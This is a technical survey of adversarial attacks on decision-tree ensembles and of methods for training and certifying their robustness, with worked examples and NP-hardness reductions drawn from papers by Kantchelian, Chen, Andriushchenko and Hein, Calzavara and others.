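# Provably robust decision stumps and tree ensembles

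## Trees, stumps, boosting and what a robustness proof says

A decision tree classifies an input through a series of tests, each comparing one feature with a threshold, and returns the value stored where the tests end. A tree ensemble adds up the outputs of many trees or takes a vote over them. Researchers who study provably robust tree ensembles look for ways to prove that no change to the input up to a given size alters the ensemble's prediction. Such a proof covers all of these changes, including any that testing could miss. They also look for ways to train ensembles for which such proofs succeed.

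Tree ensembles are standard tools for tabular data (data in rows and columns, such as account records or network logs). In *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, gradient boosting (the most common way to build a tree ensemble) made up 32% of all reported AI use cases. Transformer-based models came second with 10%. Boosted trees can no longer be assumed to be the most accurate models, however. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of model, without tuning, on 1,815 datasets. The best boosted-tree model came first on 31.6% of the datasets, the best conventional neural network on 33.9%, and TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on synthetic tables, on 34.5%. In *TabArena* (2025), a continuously updated benchmark, boosted trees also perform strongly, but deep learning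 matches them when given a larger time budget.

In some of these uses, someone gains from a wrong answer. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016) point out in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* that spammers look for small, easy changes to their content that will get it past a filter. The author of a phishing page can add a subdomain or shorten the address. In fraud and malware detection, attackers have the same incentive. Even without an attacker, a sensor or a clerk can record a value slightly wrong.

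### From one split to an ensemble

The smallest tree is the decision stump, which has a single split. For an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ with $d$ real-valued features, a stump on feature $i$ with threshold $b$ has the form

$$f(x) = w_l + w_r \, \mathbb{1}[x_i \ge b],$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The output is $w_l$ below the threshold and $w_l + w_r$ from the threshold upwards. A deeper tree goes on splitting. The input enters at the root, moves left or right at each split, and stops at a leaf, an end point that carries a number. The splits here are axis-aligned: each tests one feature against one threshold. Trees that test several features at once do exist, but Kantchelian and his co-authors note that ensembles seldom use them, partly because they are expensive to build.

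An ensemble of $T$ trees is the sum

$$F(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x),$$

and the predicted class is the sign of $F(x)$, with labels $y$ equal to $+1$ or $-1$. (Problems with more than two classes reduce to several problems of this kind.) In a random forest the trees do not depend on one another. Each typically learns from its own random resample of the data, and the forest averages their outputs or takes a vote. If every leaf carries $+1$ or $-1$ and the number of trees is odd, the majority vote is simply the sign of the sum. One formula therefore serves for forests and boosted ensembles alike, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, observe.

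Boosting builds the sum one tree at a time. The algorithm keeps the existing ensemble $F$ fixed and looks for a new tree $f$ that reduces the loss of $F + f$. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the widely used software packages for this. The loss depends on the margin $yF(x)$, the ensemble's score times the true label, which is positive when the classification is correct. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, use the exponential loss $L(yF(x)) = \exp(-yF(x))$, which splits neatly when a tree joins the ensemble:

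$$\exp\big(-y(F(x) + f(x))\big) = \exp(-yF(x)) \cdot \exp(-yf(x)).$$

The first factor does not depend on the new tree, so it acts as a weight on the training point. A point with margin 2 gets a weight of about 0.14, and a misclassified point with margin $-1$ gets about 2.7. Training therefore fits the new tree mostly to correct the ensemble's existing mistakes.

### Leaves and perturbations are both boxes

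A small tree on two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1, can divide the unit square into three rectangles. With $x_1$ on the horizontal axis, the root splits the square at $x_1 = 0.5$ with a vertical line. The right half is one leaf, with value $-1$. A second split, at $x_2 = 0.4$, divides the left half into a lower leaf with value $-1$ and an upper leaf with value $+2$. Any further split would cut a rectangle parallel to one of its sides, so the pieces remain rectangles however deep the tree grows. With $d$ features, each leaf is a box, the product of $d$ intervals. Chen and colleagues compute this box by starting with the whole space at the root and shortening one interval at each split on the way down to the leaf.

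An ℓ∞ perturbation of radius ε moves every feature by at most ε. The inputs within reach of $x$ therefore form the set

$$[x_1 - \varepsilon,\, x_1 + \varepsilon] \times \cdots \times [x_d - \varepsilon,\, x_d + \varepsilon],$$

which is again a box, with $x$ at its centre. Take the point $(0.3, 0.7)$ with label $+1$. For ε = 0.1 the reachable square runs from 0.2 to 0.4 across and from 0.6 to 0.8 upwards, which puts it wholly inside the upper-left leaf. Every one of the infinitely many reachable inputs gets the value $+2$, and a comparison of a few numbers has proved it. For ε = 0.25 the square runs from 0.05 to 0.55 across and so pokes over the vertical line. An attacker who raises $x_1$ by 0.2 lands in the right-hand leaf and gets $-1$.

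This check is easy because two boxes overlap exactly when their intervals overlap on every feature, so one can check each feature separately. Under ℓ∞, the attacker can also change each feature independently of the others. With a limit on straight-line distance, changing one feature would reduce how far the attacker could change the rest.

For a sum of trees, we overlay the drawings for the individual trees. $F$ is still constant on each of the resulting small rectangles, but there can be very many of them, and checking a general ensemble is computationally hard.

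The same geometry explains how an accurate split can be fragile. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) give an example with ten points in the plane in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*. A horizontal line classifies eight of them correctly, but it runs through the squares within which an adversary may move the points, so the adversary can reduce its accuracy to zero. Ordinary training would choose this line, even though a vertical line classifies seven of the ten correctly whatever the adversary does.

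### The worst-case margin and the training problem

To make training prefer the vertical line, one has to put the adversary into the objective. The worst-case margin of a point is the smallest margin over all allowed perturbations,

$$G(x, y) = \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \, y F(x + \delta).$$

If $G(x,y)$ is positive, every input in the box gets the correct label. If it is zero or negative, at least one does not (a score of exactly zero counts as a failure). In the example above the worst-case margin is 2 at ε = 0.1 and $-1$ at ε = 0.25. The robust loss of a training point is likewise the largest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause, and robust training minimises the sum of these losses over the $n$ training points:

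$$\min_{F} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(y_i F(x_i + \delta_i)\big).$$

Setting ε to zero gives ordinary training. The order of the two operations matters, as Andriushchenko and Hein stress, because reversing it would give a different problem. The model is chosen first, and the adversary, knowing the model, then picks the worst change for each point separately.

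The inner maximum looks awkward, since it runs over a continuum of perturbations and involves a nonlinear loss. But the exponential loss always falls as the margin rises. Suppose the leaves within reach of some point give it margins of 2, 0.5 and $-1$. The corresponding losses are about 0.14, 0.61 and 2.72, in exactly the reverse order, so the perturbation with the largest loss is the one with the smallest margin. In general, for any decreasing loss,

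$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(yF(x+\delta)\big) = L\Big(\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} yF(x+\delta)\Big) = L\big(G(x,y)\big).$$

The logistic loss, $\ln(1 + \exp(-yF(x)))$, has the same property. Because of this identity, a routine for checking a finished ensemble also computes the loss needed to train one. When computing $G$ exactly takes too much computation, a lower bound on $G$ can be used instead. Applying $L$ to that bound gives an upper bound on the robust loss, which a training algorithm can minimize.

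### Attacks, exact checks and certificates

*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes stability from robustness. A classifier is stable at an input if no allowed perturbation changes its prediction, and robust there if the prediction is also correct. Requiring correctness rules out the trivial solution of always returning the same class, which is perfectly stable but useless. The exact robust test error therefore counts every test point that the ensemble already gets wrong, as well as every point that some allowed perturbation makes it get wrong.

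An attack is a search for such a perturbation. When it succeeds, it produces a concrete altered input that anybody can feed to the model. When it fails, the point may be robust or the search may have been poor. The error under an attack can therefore only understate the exact robust error. A certificate comes from the other side. It is a proved lower bound on the worst-case margin, and if the bound is positive the matter is closed for that point and that ε. If the bound is negative, the point may still be robust and the bound merely too loose to show it. Counting all unproved points as errors gives the certified robust test error, and so

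$$\text{error under an attack} \;\le\; \text{exact robust error} \;\le\; \text{certified robust error}.$$

The certified error can be much higher than the exact robust error. Andriushchenko and Hein trained boosted trees with no defence on a diabetes dataset whose features they had scaled to run from 0 to 1. The test error was 22.7%. At ε = 0.05, the exact robust error was 55.2%, but a quick bound that treats each tree separately could only certify an error of at most 61.7%. For the patients who make up the 6.5-point difference, the model was robust but the bound was too loose to prove it. On images of the handwritten digits 2 and 6, at ε = 0.3, the exact robust error was 89.6% and the certified error was 100%, so the bound certified none of the images even though about a tenth were safe. A high certified error alone therefore doesn't show whether the model is fragile or the bound is loose.

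Exact checks can also run out of time. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) used a mixed-integer program to test a random forest and an XGBoost model that flag malicious network traffic. A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver can settle it exactly, but sometimes only after an exponentially long search. A malicious connection counted as certified only if the solver proved that no allowed change would take it below the alarm threshold. Some cases stayed undecided, so the result was a range. At ε = 0.5, on standardised features, the XGBoost model provably detected between 99.3% and 99.7% of the attacked connections. The paper also used heuristic searches, and Zaro calls their outcome the worst case over the attacks tried, "not a certified bound".

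### Why the methods for neural networks do not carry over

Most attacks on neural networks use the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a tiny change in each feature. The fast gradient sign method moves every feature by ε in the direction that raises the loss, and projected gradient descent takes several smaller steps of the same kind. Adversarial training adds these altered inputs to the network's training set and also uses gradients to adjust the weights.

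A tree's output is constant inside each leaf and jumps at the thresholds, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the thresholds. A zero gradient doesn't show how far away the next threshold is. In their work on training, Chen and colleagues found that the defences for deep networks available in 2019 all assumed a differentiable model, so none applied directly to trees. Network verifiers did not carry over directly either, because most of the efficient ones replace the network's smooth or piecewise-linear activation functions with simpler convex bounds, and an ensemble of step functions has no such activations.

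Estimating the gradient from outside does not solve this problem, and it can make a model look much more robust than it is. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) attacked an XGBoost model that recognises phishing addresses from 48 features. They averaged its accuracy over perturbation sizes from zero to 0.3 standard deviations per feature. Under ZOO, which changes each feature slightly and measures how the loss responds, the average was 0.980, compared with an accuracy of 0.981 without an attack. The small changes nearly always stayed inside the same leaves, so the measured slopes were close to zero and the attack moved more or less at random. Running it for ten times as many steps did not improve it. Square Attack, which tries random jumps and keeps those that raise the loss, reduced the average to 0.362. HopSkipJump, which uses only the predicted label, reduced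 it to 0.653 on a smaller sample.

Testing with ZOO alone would have made the classifier look nearly invulnerable. The 0.362 figure comes from 150 queries per input, and a better search could lower it further. Zaro's much higher numbers for XGBoost do not contradict this result, because the data were different and Zaro let the attacker alter only 42 of 82 features, reasoning that a sender does not control how the other machine replies. Zaro guesses that many of the model's splits use the fixed features, but did not test this.

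A tree has a finite list of thresholds instead of slopes, and its output is constant between them. Anyone with access to the model can read these thresholds, so an attacker or a verifier can work through combinations of leaves directly.

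## Attacks on tree ensembles and the first defences without a guarantee (2015–2019)

Because an ensemble has a finite list of thresholds, a solver can find the smallest change that fools it, and not merely some change that does. Kantchelian and colleagues set up the attack in this way. For an input $x$ and a classifier $c$, they look for the nearest input that $c$ puts in the other class:

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x') \ne c(x).$$

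The answer depends on how one measures the distance $d$, and they used four measures. The ℓ0 distance is the number of features that change, ℓ1 is the sum of the sizes of the changes, ℓ2 is the straight-line distance, and ℓ∞ is the largest change to any feature. For tree ensembles, they wrote the search as a mixed-integer program, whose solution is the true minimum.

### Accurate models that break easily

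Kantchelian and colleagues tested the models on telling handwritten 2s from 6s in MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 grey pixels with values between 0 and 1. They used 11,876 training images and 1,990 test images, and tuned the settings directly on the test set because they wanted the best possible model of each kind. They then picked 100 test images that every model classified correctly, and looked for the smallest change to each that would make a model misclassify it.

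They compared seven models. Two logistic regressions had a test error of 1.5%. The other five had errors of 0.20% to 0.25%, or four to five images out of 1,990. These five were an ensemble of 1,000 boosted trees of depth 4, a random forest of 80 trees, a small neural network, a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, and a model that takes the maximum over thirty linear classifiers for each digit. They were too close in accuracy to prefer one over another, but the boosted trees and the forest were the least robust under all four distances.

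In their later work on training, Chen and colleagues rebuilt the boosted model with the same settings. On average, a change of 0.064 per pixel, about 16 steps on a grey scale of 255, was enough to make it misclassify an image. The position of the thresholds may explain why so little is needed. Histograms by Andriushchenko and Hein show that more than 80% of MNIST pixels are exactly 0 or 1, and that ordinary boosted trees often place their thresholds very close to those values. A threshold just above 0 separates blank paper from the faintest ink in clean images, but a barely visible change is enough to push a blank pixel across it.

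The result also bore on the debate about why neural networks are fragile. One explanation was that they behave almost linearly around each input, so many small changes add up. Tree ensembles are made of step functions and are therefore highly nonlinear, yet they were even more fragile than neural networks.

The comparison was slightly uneven, though, because the solver found the exact minimum change only for the trees, the linear models and the maximum-of-linear model. For the neural network and the support vector machine, Kantchelian and colleagues had to use heuristic searches, which can miss a smaller change, so these two models may look more robust than they are. But the trees also did worse than the other models measured exactly, so they were clearly fragile on this task.

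Trees are not always the weakest choice. When Zaro tested the tree-based traffic detectors and two neural networks against the same restricted attacker, the trees held up better, which Zaro had not expected. At ε = 0.2 the random forest provably caught at least 99.8% of the attacked connections, while ordinary attacks reduced the detection rate to 90.9% for a convolutional network and 94.6% for a transformer. At ε = 0.5 the forest still caught at least 98.8%, while the convolutional network fell to 18.7% and the transformer to 66.7%.

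### Adversarial boosting

Kantchelian and colleagues also tried to make the boosted trees more robust by training them on attacked images. Their exact solver was far too slow for this, so they built a faster attack for the ℓ0 distance. It changes one pixel at a time, each time choosing the pixel and new value that push the score furthest in the wrong direction. The attack goes through each tree once and follows every branch that could be reached by changing a single pixel. At each leaf, it records which pixel has to change, to what range of values, and by how much the tree's output would move. It then adds up these output changes across all the trees to find the best single-pixel change.

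Adversarial boosting runs this attack before fitting each new tree. The attack alters up to 28 pixels in every training image to reduce the margin as much as it can. Kantchelian and colleagues reasoned that 28 pixels, the length of the image's diagonal, are too few to turn a 2 into a 6. Boosting then fits the next tree to the original images and the altered copies, which keep their correct labels. The following round replaces the copies with new ones. Over 1,000 rounds the procedure generated more than 11 million altered images, although no tree was trained on more than 24,000 images.

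The hardened model needed trees of depth 6 instead of 4, and its test error was 0.20%, slightly lower than before. It was harder to fool under ℓ0 than any of the seven original models, but easier to fool under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ than the undefended boosted trees.

The ℓ0 gain is less certain than the losses under the other distances. The solver had not finished with the hardened model after a day, so the published distances are those of the smallest changes it found within an hour. If smaller changes exist, the gain is smaller than it looked and the losses are larger.

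Vos and Verwer (2020), in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, conclude from this result that the attack used in training has to closely match the one expected in use. An ℓ0 attacker can set a chosen pixel to any value, so a threshold at 0.01 is no easier to cross than one at 0.5. Training against this attacker can make the model robust by spreading its decision over many pixels, and the thresholds may stay low. An ℓ∞ attacker, who can change all 784 pixels slightly at once, could then cross many of them.

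Chen and colleagues offer a different explanation, which is that boosting never revises a finished tree. The images altered in round 500 exploit weaknesses in the first 499 trees, but only the trees from number 500 onwards are trained on them. These later trees can outweigh the earliest ones, which were fitted when there was hardly any model to attack, but cannot change their thresholds. In a neural network, by contrast, training on each new batch of altered inputs can adjust all the weights.

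A later experiment helps to separate the two explanations. Andriushchenko and Hein ran adversarial boosting on the same pair of digits, using ℓ∞ attacks found by a simple random search. At ε = 0.3, the exact robust test error fell from 89.6% to 15.1%, while the ordinary test error rose from 0.4% to 2.3%. Using the matching attack helped a great deal, so the order of boosting cannot be the only reason for the 2016 failure. It probably plays a part, though, because the version that did best on held-out data had only six trees, even though training could run for up to 150 rounds, and many thresholds still lay close to 0 or 1. Andriushchenko and Hein suspect that adversarial training may not suit models built in stages.

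### Scoring each split by its worst case

Chen and colleagues put the attacker into the construction of every tree, starting with the first. Ordinary tree building tries each feature $j$ and threshold $\eta$ at a node, computes a score $S$ for how much the split would help, and keeps the split with the highest score. Their robust version gives each split the lowest score that an attacker could cause by moving the training points:

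$$RS(j, \eta) = \min_{\|x_i' - x_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \text{ for all } i} S(j, \eta; x_1', \dots, x_n').$$

It then keeps the split whose worst score is highest. In the earlier example of ten points in the plane, this rule picks the vertical line.

Only changes to feature $j$ affect a split on that feature, and only points within ε of the threshold can cross it. Each of these points can end up on either side, so $m$ of them have $2^m$ possible arrangements, which is more than a billion for thirty points. Finding the worst arrangement is an integer problem, with a variable equal to 0 or 1 for each point's side. Chen and colleagues note that this problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case quickly. Training would have to solve one such problem for every candidate threshold on every feature at every node.

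The score used in XGBoost shows why counting the points isn't enough:

$$S = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{G_L^2}{H_L + \lambda} + \frac{G_R^2}{H_R + \lambda} - \frac{(G_L + G_R)^2}{H_L + H_R + \lambda}\right] - \gamma.$$

Here $G_L$ and $H_L$ are the sums of the first and second derivatives of the loss over the points on the left, $G_R$ and $H_R$ are the same sums for the right, and λ and γ are constants that penalize large leaf values and extra leaves, respectively. The derivatives differ from point to point, so it matters which points cross, not just how many.

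Chen and colleagues therefore compute the score for just four arrangements and take the lowest:

- no point moves;
- all the points within ε of the threshold go to the right;
- they all go to the left;
- they all swap sides.

This takes constant time per candidate split. For single trees that use information gain, an older score based only on class counts, they use a separate approximation. It assumes that the attacker tries to make the proportion of each class that goes left as equal as possible, since a split that divides both classes in the same proportion has zero information gain.

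A small example shows when the four arrangements are enough. There are eight points, four labelled −1 and four labelled +1, and the loss is half the squared error. λ and γ are zero and the initial prediction is zero, so the total loss before the split is 4. Three negative points lie far to the left of the threshold and three positive points far to the right. The last negative point lies just to the left and the last positive point just to the right, both within ε of the threshold. If neither moves, the split is perfect and scores 4. If both go to the same side, the score is 2.4, and if they swap sides, it is 1. Only these two points can cross the threshold, so the four arrangements cover every case and the approximation finds the true worst case, a score of 1.

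If both of these points lie just to the right of the threshold, all four arrangements give a score of 2.4. But the attacker can move the positive point to the left and leave the negative one in place, which gives a score of 1. None of the four arrangements includes this move.

### What the robust splits achieved

Chen and colleagues built the four-case score into XGBoost and used the exact attack to measure the robustness of the resulting models wherever the solver could handle the problem. The distances below are averages over test points that the model classified correctly. The cod-rna dataset is for recognising RNA sequences from eight features, and ijcnn1 is a standard benchmark with 22 features.

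| Dataset | ε in training | Accuracy, ordinary → robust | Mean smallest ℓ∞ change, ordinary → robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 2 versus 6 | 0.3 | 99.8% → 99.7% | 0.064 → 0.315 |
| breast-cancer | 0.3 | 96.4% → 97.8% | 0.201 → 0.406 |
| diabetes | 0.2 | 77.3% → 78.6% | 0.047 → 0.114 |
| ijcnn1 | 0.1 | 98.0% → 95.9% | 0.031 → 0.037 |
| cod-rna | 0.2 | 96.5% → 88.0% | 0.034 → 0.054 |

On the digits, the attacker needed changes almost five times as large, while accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points. The model also became harder to fool under ℓ1 and ℓ2, where adversarial boosting had reduced robustness. The mean smallest change needed to fool it rose from 0.721 to 1.843 under ℓ1 and from 0.182 to 0.781 under ℓ2. This makes sense if the robust splits move thresholds away from the data, because crossing a threshold then takes a larger change under any of these norms.

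The gain on cod-rna was much smaller, and accuracy fell by 8.5 points. The mean distance of 0.054 was only about a quarter of the ε that Chen and colleagues used in training, and on diabetes and ijcnn1 it was also well below the training ε. Training with the four-case score at some radius therefore does not make a model robust at that radius.

Their results on all ten MNIST digits support the point about early trees. These experiments used a heuristic attack because the exact one handles only two classes. With the first 20 trees, the robust model's mean distance was already 0.330, compared with 0.033 for ordinary boosting. With 200 trees, the distances were 0.373 and 0.072, and both models had 98.0% accuracy.

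Many points can still be fragile when the mean distance to the nearest error is large, and a heuristic attack can overestimate that distance. For the robust model of 2s and 6s, the same heuristic found a mean distance of 0.406, but the true value was 0.315. Andriushchenko and Hein later computed the exact robust error of the robust ten-digit model. At ε = 0.3, well below the reported mean distance of 0.373, the robust error was 31.2%, compared with an ordinary test error of 2%.

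### Why the four-case score gives no bound

The lowest of four scores may be well above the lowest of all possible scores but can never be below it, so the approximation tends to make a split look safer than it is. In the example with both movable points on the right, a score of 2.4 suggests that the loss after the split is at most 4 − 2.4 = 1.6. But with the ordinary leaf values for this split, −1 on the left and 0.6 on the right, an attacker can raise the loss to 3.52 by moving the positive point to the left.

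Computing the worst score exactly would not fully solve the problem. That score is 1, which gives an estimated loss of 3, still less than 3.52. The formula assumes that each leaf takes the best value for the points that land in it after the attack, but in practice the leaf values are fixed before it. The modification by Chen and colleagues changes only how XGBoost chooses splits.

In an ensemble, the score for a new split also does not account for an attack's effect on the existing trees. XGBoost computes the derivatives in the score from those trees' output at the unaltered point. But a change that moves the point across the new threshold may also move it across thresholds in the existing trees and lower the margin further. So even a good worst-case score for every split in every tree does not bound the largest loss an attacker can cause in the finished ensemble.

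### Treant

A tree can also become less robust as it grows. In *TREANT*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2019) designed a training algorithm to prevent this. They also wanted to model attacks on tabular data more realistically, since an attacker cannot fake some features and can change others in only one direction.

They describe the attacker through rewriting rules and a budget. A rule has the form

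$$[a, b] \xrightarrow{f}_{k} [\delta_l, \delta_u],$$

which means that if feature $f$ lies between $a$ and $b$, the attacker may add any amount between $\delta_l$ and $\delta_u$ to it, at a cost of $k$. The attacker can apply rules in any order, and repeatedly, until the budget runs out. For a census dataset, for example, a divorced person can claim never to have married at a cost of 1. Lowering one's education by one level costs 20, adding up to $2,000 of capital gains costs 50, and adding up to four working hours a week costs 100. With a budget of 120, someone could add the hours and drop one level of education, or drop six levels and leave the hours alone.

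For each candidate split, Treant sorts the training points into three groups: those that go left whatever the attacker does, those that always go right, and those whose side depends on the attacker. The last group is the one that forced Chen and colleagues to approximate. Treant avoids the exponential search by choosing the leaf values $u_L$ and $u_R$ so as to minimise

$$\sum_{\text{left}} \ell(u_L, y_i) + \sum_{\text{right}} \ell(u_R, y_i) + \sum_{\text{unknown}} \max\{\ell(u_L, y_i),\, \ell(u_R, y_i)\}.$$

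Once the leaf values are given, the attacker does best to send each unknown point to the side with the larger loss, regardless of where the other points go. If the loss $\ell$ is convex, the sum of these losses is also convex, and standard numerical methods can find its minimum.

Calzavara and colleagues illustrate this with seven points labelled −2, −1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2, using squared error. An ordinary split puts the first three points in the left leaf, with leaf values −1 and 2, for a loss of 2. The attacker can push the point labelled 0 into the right leaf, which raises the loss to 5. Treant sets the leaf values to −1.5 and 1.6 instead, which reduces the loss under attack to 3.7.

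At the next split, Treant treats the point labelled 0 as belonging on the right, because the attacker would send it there. Splitting the right-hand leaf again puts that point in a new leaf with value 1, where its loss is 1. The attacker then causes a larger loss by leaving the point on the left, where its loss is 2.25. The total loss under attack rises to 3.75, so the extra split makes the tree slightly worse.

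Treant prevents this by requiring what Calzavara and colleagues call attack invariance. When a split replaces a leaf, the attacker's best options for each point in that leaf must still include one of the new leaves. In the example, the point labelled 0 must therefore have a loss of at least 2.25 on the right. The new leaf gets the value 1.5 instead of 1, and the loss under attack falls to 3. The algorithm passes such constraints down the tree as the tree grows. They make some predictions worse than they could be, so that the attack assumed during training remains the strongest one.

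This makes the training loss under attack correct for a single tree, although the tree may not be optimal. It does not give a guarantee for new data or for a whole ensemble. Calzavara and colleagues trained each tree separately and combined them in a random forest. They tested the forest against every attack that the rules allowed and that could change the outcome of some split.

Performance was measured by the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. With the largest budgets, Treant reached 0.887 on the census data, 0.801 on wine quality and 0.744 on credit card defaults. Adversarial boosting, with an exhaustive attack in place of the heuristic one, reached 0.793, 0.732 and 0.622 in the same order. The four-case trees reached only 0.528, 0.544 and 0.613.

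Calzavara and colleagues blame the poor result of the four-case trees on the incomplete set of cases and the lack of attack invariance. The type of attacker must also matter, because Andriushchenko and Hein found that, under ℓ∞ perturbations, four-case trees had a lower exact robust error than adversarial boosting on six of eight datasets.

Treant's precision makes it slow to train. According to Vos and Verwer, its running time grows with the square of the number of training points and doubles with every added rule. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, gave each method 48 hours per dataset for training, tuning and verification. Treant mostly failed to finish on the three largest datasets, even though they had been cut to 10,000 records. Random forests using a fast version of Chen and colleagues' split score were one of the two best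 methods relative to training time.

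## Why one tree is easy to check and a sum of trees is hard (2015–2019)

None of these early defences came with a proof about the finished model. One pass over the leaves is enough to produce such a proof for a single tree. In a sum of trees, the leaves an attacker would like to combine may be impossible to reach with the same input, and finding which combinations are possible is a hard search problem.

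### One tree: the nearest wrong leaf

Each leaf is a box, so a verifier can measure how far the input lies from it. In their work on verification, Chen and colleagues do this one feature at a time. If a leaf requires feature $t$ to lie above $l_t$ and no higher than $r_t$, the input $x$ has to change on that feature by

$$e_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } l_t < x_t \le r_t, \\ x_t - r_t & \text{if } x_t > r_t, \\ l_t - x_t & \text{if } x_t \le l_t. \end{cases}$$

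An ℓ∞ attacker can change all the features at once, so only the largest change matters, and the distance from $x$ to the leaf is $\max_t e_t$. The exact radius $r^*$, which is the size of the smallest change that alters the prediction, is the distance from $x$ to the nearest leaf with the wrong label.

Take the input $x = (0.35, 0.2)$ and a tree with three splits. The root tests whether $x_1 \le 0.5$. If so, the tree next tests whether $x_2 \le 0.3$; if not, it tests whether $x_2 \le 0.6$. Either second test leads to a leaf labelled + if the inequality holds and − if it doesn't.

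| Leaf | Label | Change to $x_1$ | Change to $x_2$ | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 \le 0.5$, $x_2 \le 0.3$ | + | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1 \le 0.5$, $x_2 > 0.3$ | − | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| $x_1 > 0.5$, $x_2 \le 0.6$ | + | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| $x_1 > 0.5$, $x_2 > 0.6$ | − | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The input starts in the first leaf, which has the label +. The nearest leaf labelled − is 0.1 away, so $r^* = 0.1$. (At exactly $x_2 = 0.3$ the input still goes to the + leaf, so the prediction holds for ε = 0.1 and fails for any larger ε.)

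Computing every box in full takes time proportional to $nd$, for a tree with $n$ nodes and $d$ features. Chen and colleagues reduce this to time proportional to $n$ by tracking the distance while traversing the whole tree. The distance starts at zero. Moving to the child on the input's own side of a threshold $\eta$ leaves it unchanged, and moving to the other side raises it to $|x_t - \eta|$ if it was lower. On the way to the last leaf in the table, crossing 0.5 raises the distance to 0.15 and crossing 0.6 raises it to 0.4. Each node takes a fixed number of steps, however many features the data have, and one pass gives the answer for every ε.

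### A second tree can contradict the first

Now let the + and − leaves have the values +1 and −1, and add a second tree with a single split. This tree returns −0.5 if $x_2 \le 0.1$ and +1.5 otherwise. The input has the true label +1, and the two trees give it a score of 1 + 1.5 = 2.5.

At ε = 0.2, the attacker can move $x_2$ anywhere from 0 to 0.4. Raising it above 0.3 reduces the first tree's output to −1, and lowering it to 0.1 reduces the second's to −0.5. No value of $x_2$ does both, and either move leaves a total of 0.5, so the worst-case margin is 0.5 and the prediction is safe. A verifier that finds the worst leaf in each tree separately gets a tree-wise bound of −1 − 0.5 = −1.5 and cannot certify the input. This bound is valid because the attacker can never do better than the worst leaf in every tree, but it also counts impossible attacks.

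An exact check must consider which leaves can occur together, and the number of combinations grows very quickly. The boosted model that Chen and colleagues trained on the diabetes dataset has 20 trees of depth 5, so each tree has up to 32 leaves. Picking one leaf from each tree gives up to $32^{20}$ combinations, or about $10^{30}$. Most of them are contradictory or require a larger perturbation than is allowed, but a verifier needs a way to rule them out. Sums of stumps avoid this difficulty because each stump depends on only one feature, so a verifier can find the worst case for each feature separately.

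### Turning a logic problem into an ensemble

Kantchelian and colleagues proved that the difficulty is general by showing how to turn any instance of 3-SAT, a logic problem, into a tree ensemble. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "$a$ or not $b$ or $c$", each with three variables or negated variables. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is easy to check and that a method that always found one in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size) could be adapted to do the same for every other problem with easily checked solutions. No one knows whether such a method exists. This is the open question of whether P equals NP.

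The construction uses one feature for each variable, with $x_i > 0.5$ standing for "true", and one tree for each clause. Suppose the formula has 13 clauses and one of them is "$x_0$ or not $x_1$ or $x_2$". Its tree tests the three variables in turn:

- If $x_0$ is true, the clause is true, and the tree returns +1.
- Otherwise, if $x_1$ is false, the tree returns +1.
- Otherwise, if $x_2$ is true, the tree returns +1.
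- Otherwise the clause is false, and the tree returns −13.

If an input makes all 13 clauses true, the ensemble's score is 13. If it makes any clause false, the score is at most −13 + 12 = −1. So an input with a positive score exists exactly when the formula has a solution. Building the ensemble takes time proportional to the length of the formula, so a quick way to decide whether an ensemble ever returns a positive score would also solve 3-SAT quickly. Anyone can also check a proposed input quickly by running it through the trees, so the problem is NP-complete.

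This argument sets no limit on the size of the change. Kantchelian and colleagues conclude that finding the smallest change is hard under any distance, because the attacker must first know whether the other class is reachable at all. Certification is a narrower problem because it concerns one input and one radius ε. The argument does not settle whether that problem is easy when the trees and ε are both small.

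### Two splits per tree are enough

They do not, and a variation on the same construction shows why. A tree with two splits can represent a clause with two variables, such as "$a$ or not $b$". A polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether all the clauses of such a formula can be true together, which is the 2-SAT problem. But deciding whether at least $k$ of the $m$ clauses can be true together, known as MAX-2-SAT, is NP-complete.

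To encode it, let the tree for each clause return $1 - c$ if the clause is true and $-c$ if it is false, with

$$c = \frac{k - \tfrac{1}{2}}{m}.$$

If an input makes $s$ clauses true, the ensemble's score is

$$F(x) = s - mc = s - k + \tfrac{1}{2},$$

which is positive if $s \ge k$ and negative otherwise. Consider the four clauses "$a$ or $b$", "$a$ or not $b$", "not $a$ or $b$" and "not $a$ or not $b$". Every choice of $a$ and $b$ makes exactly three of them true. For $k = 3$ the leaf values are 0.375 and −0.625, and the score is always 0.5. For $k = 4$ they are 0.125 and −0.875, and the score is always −0.5.

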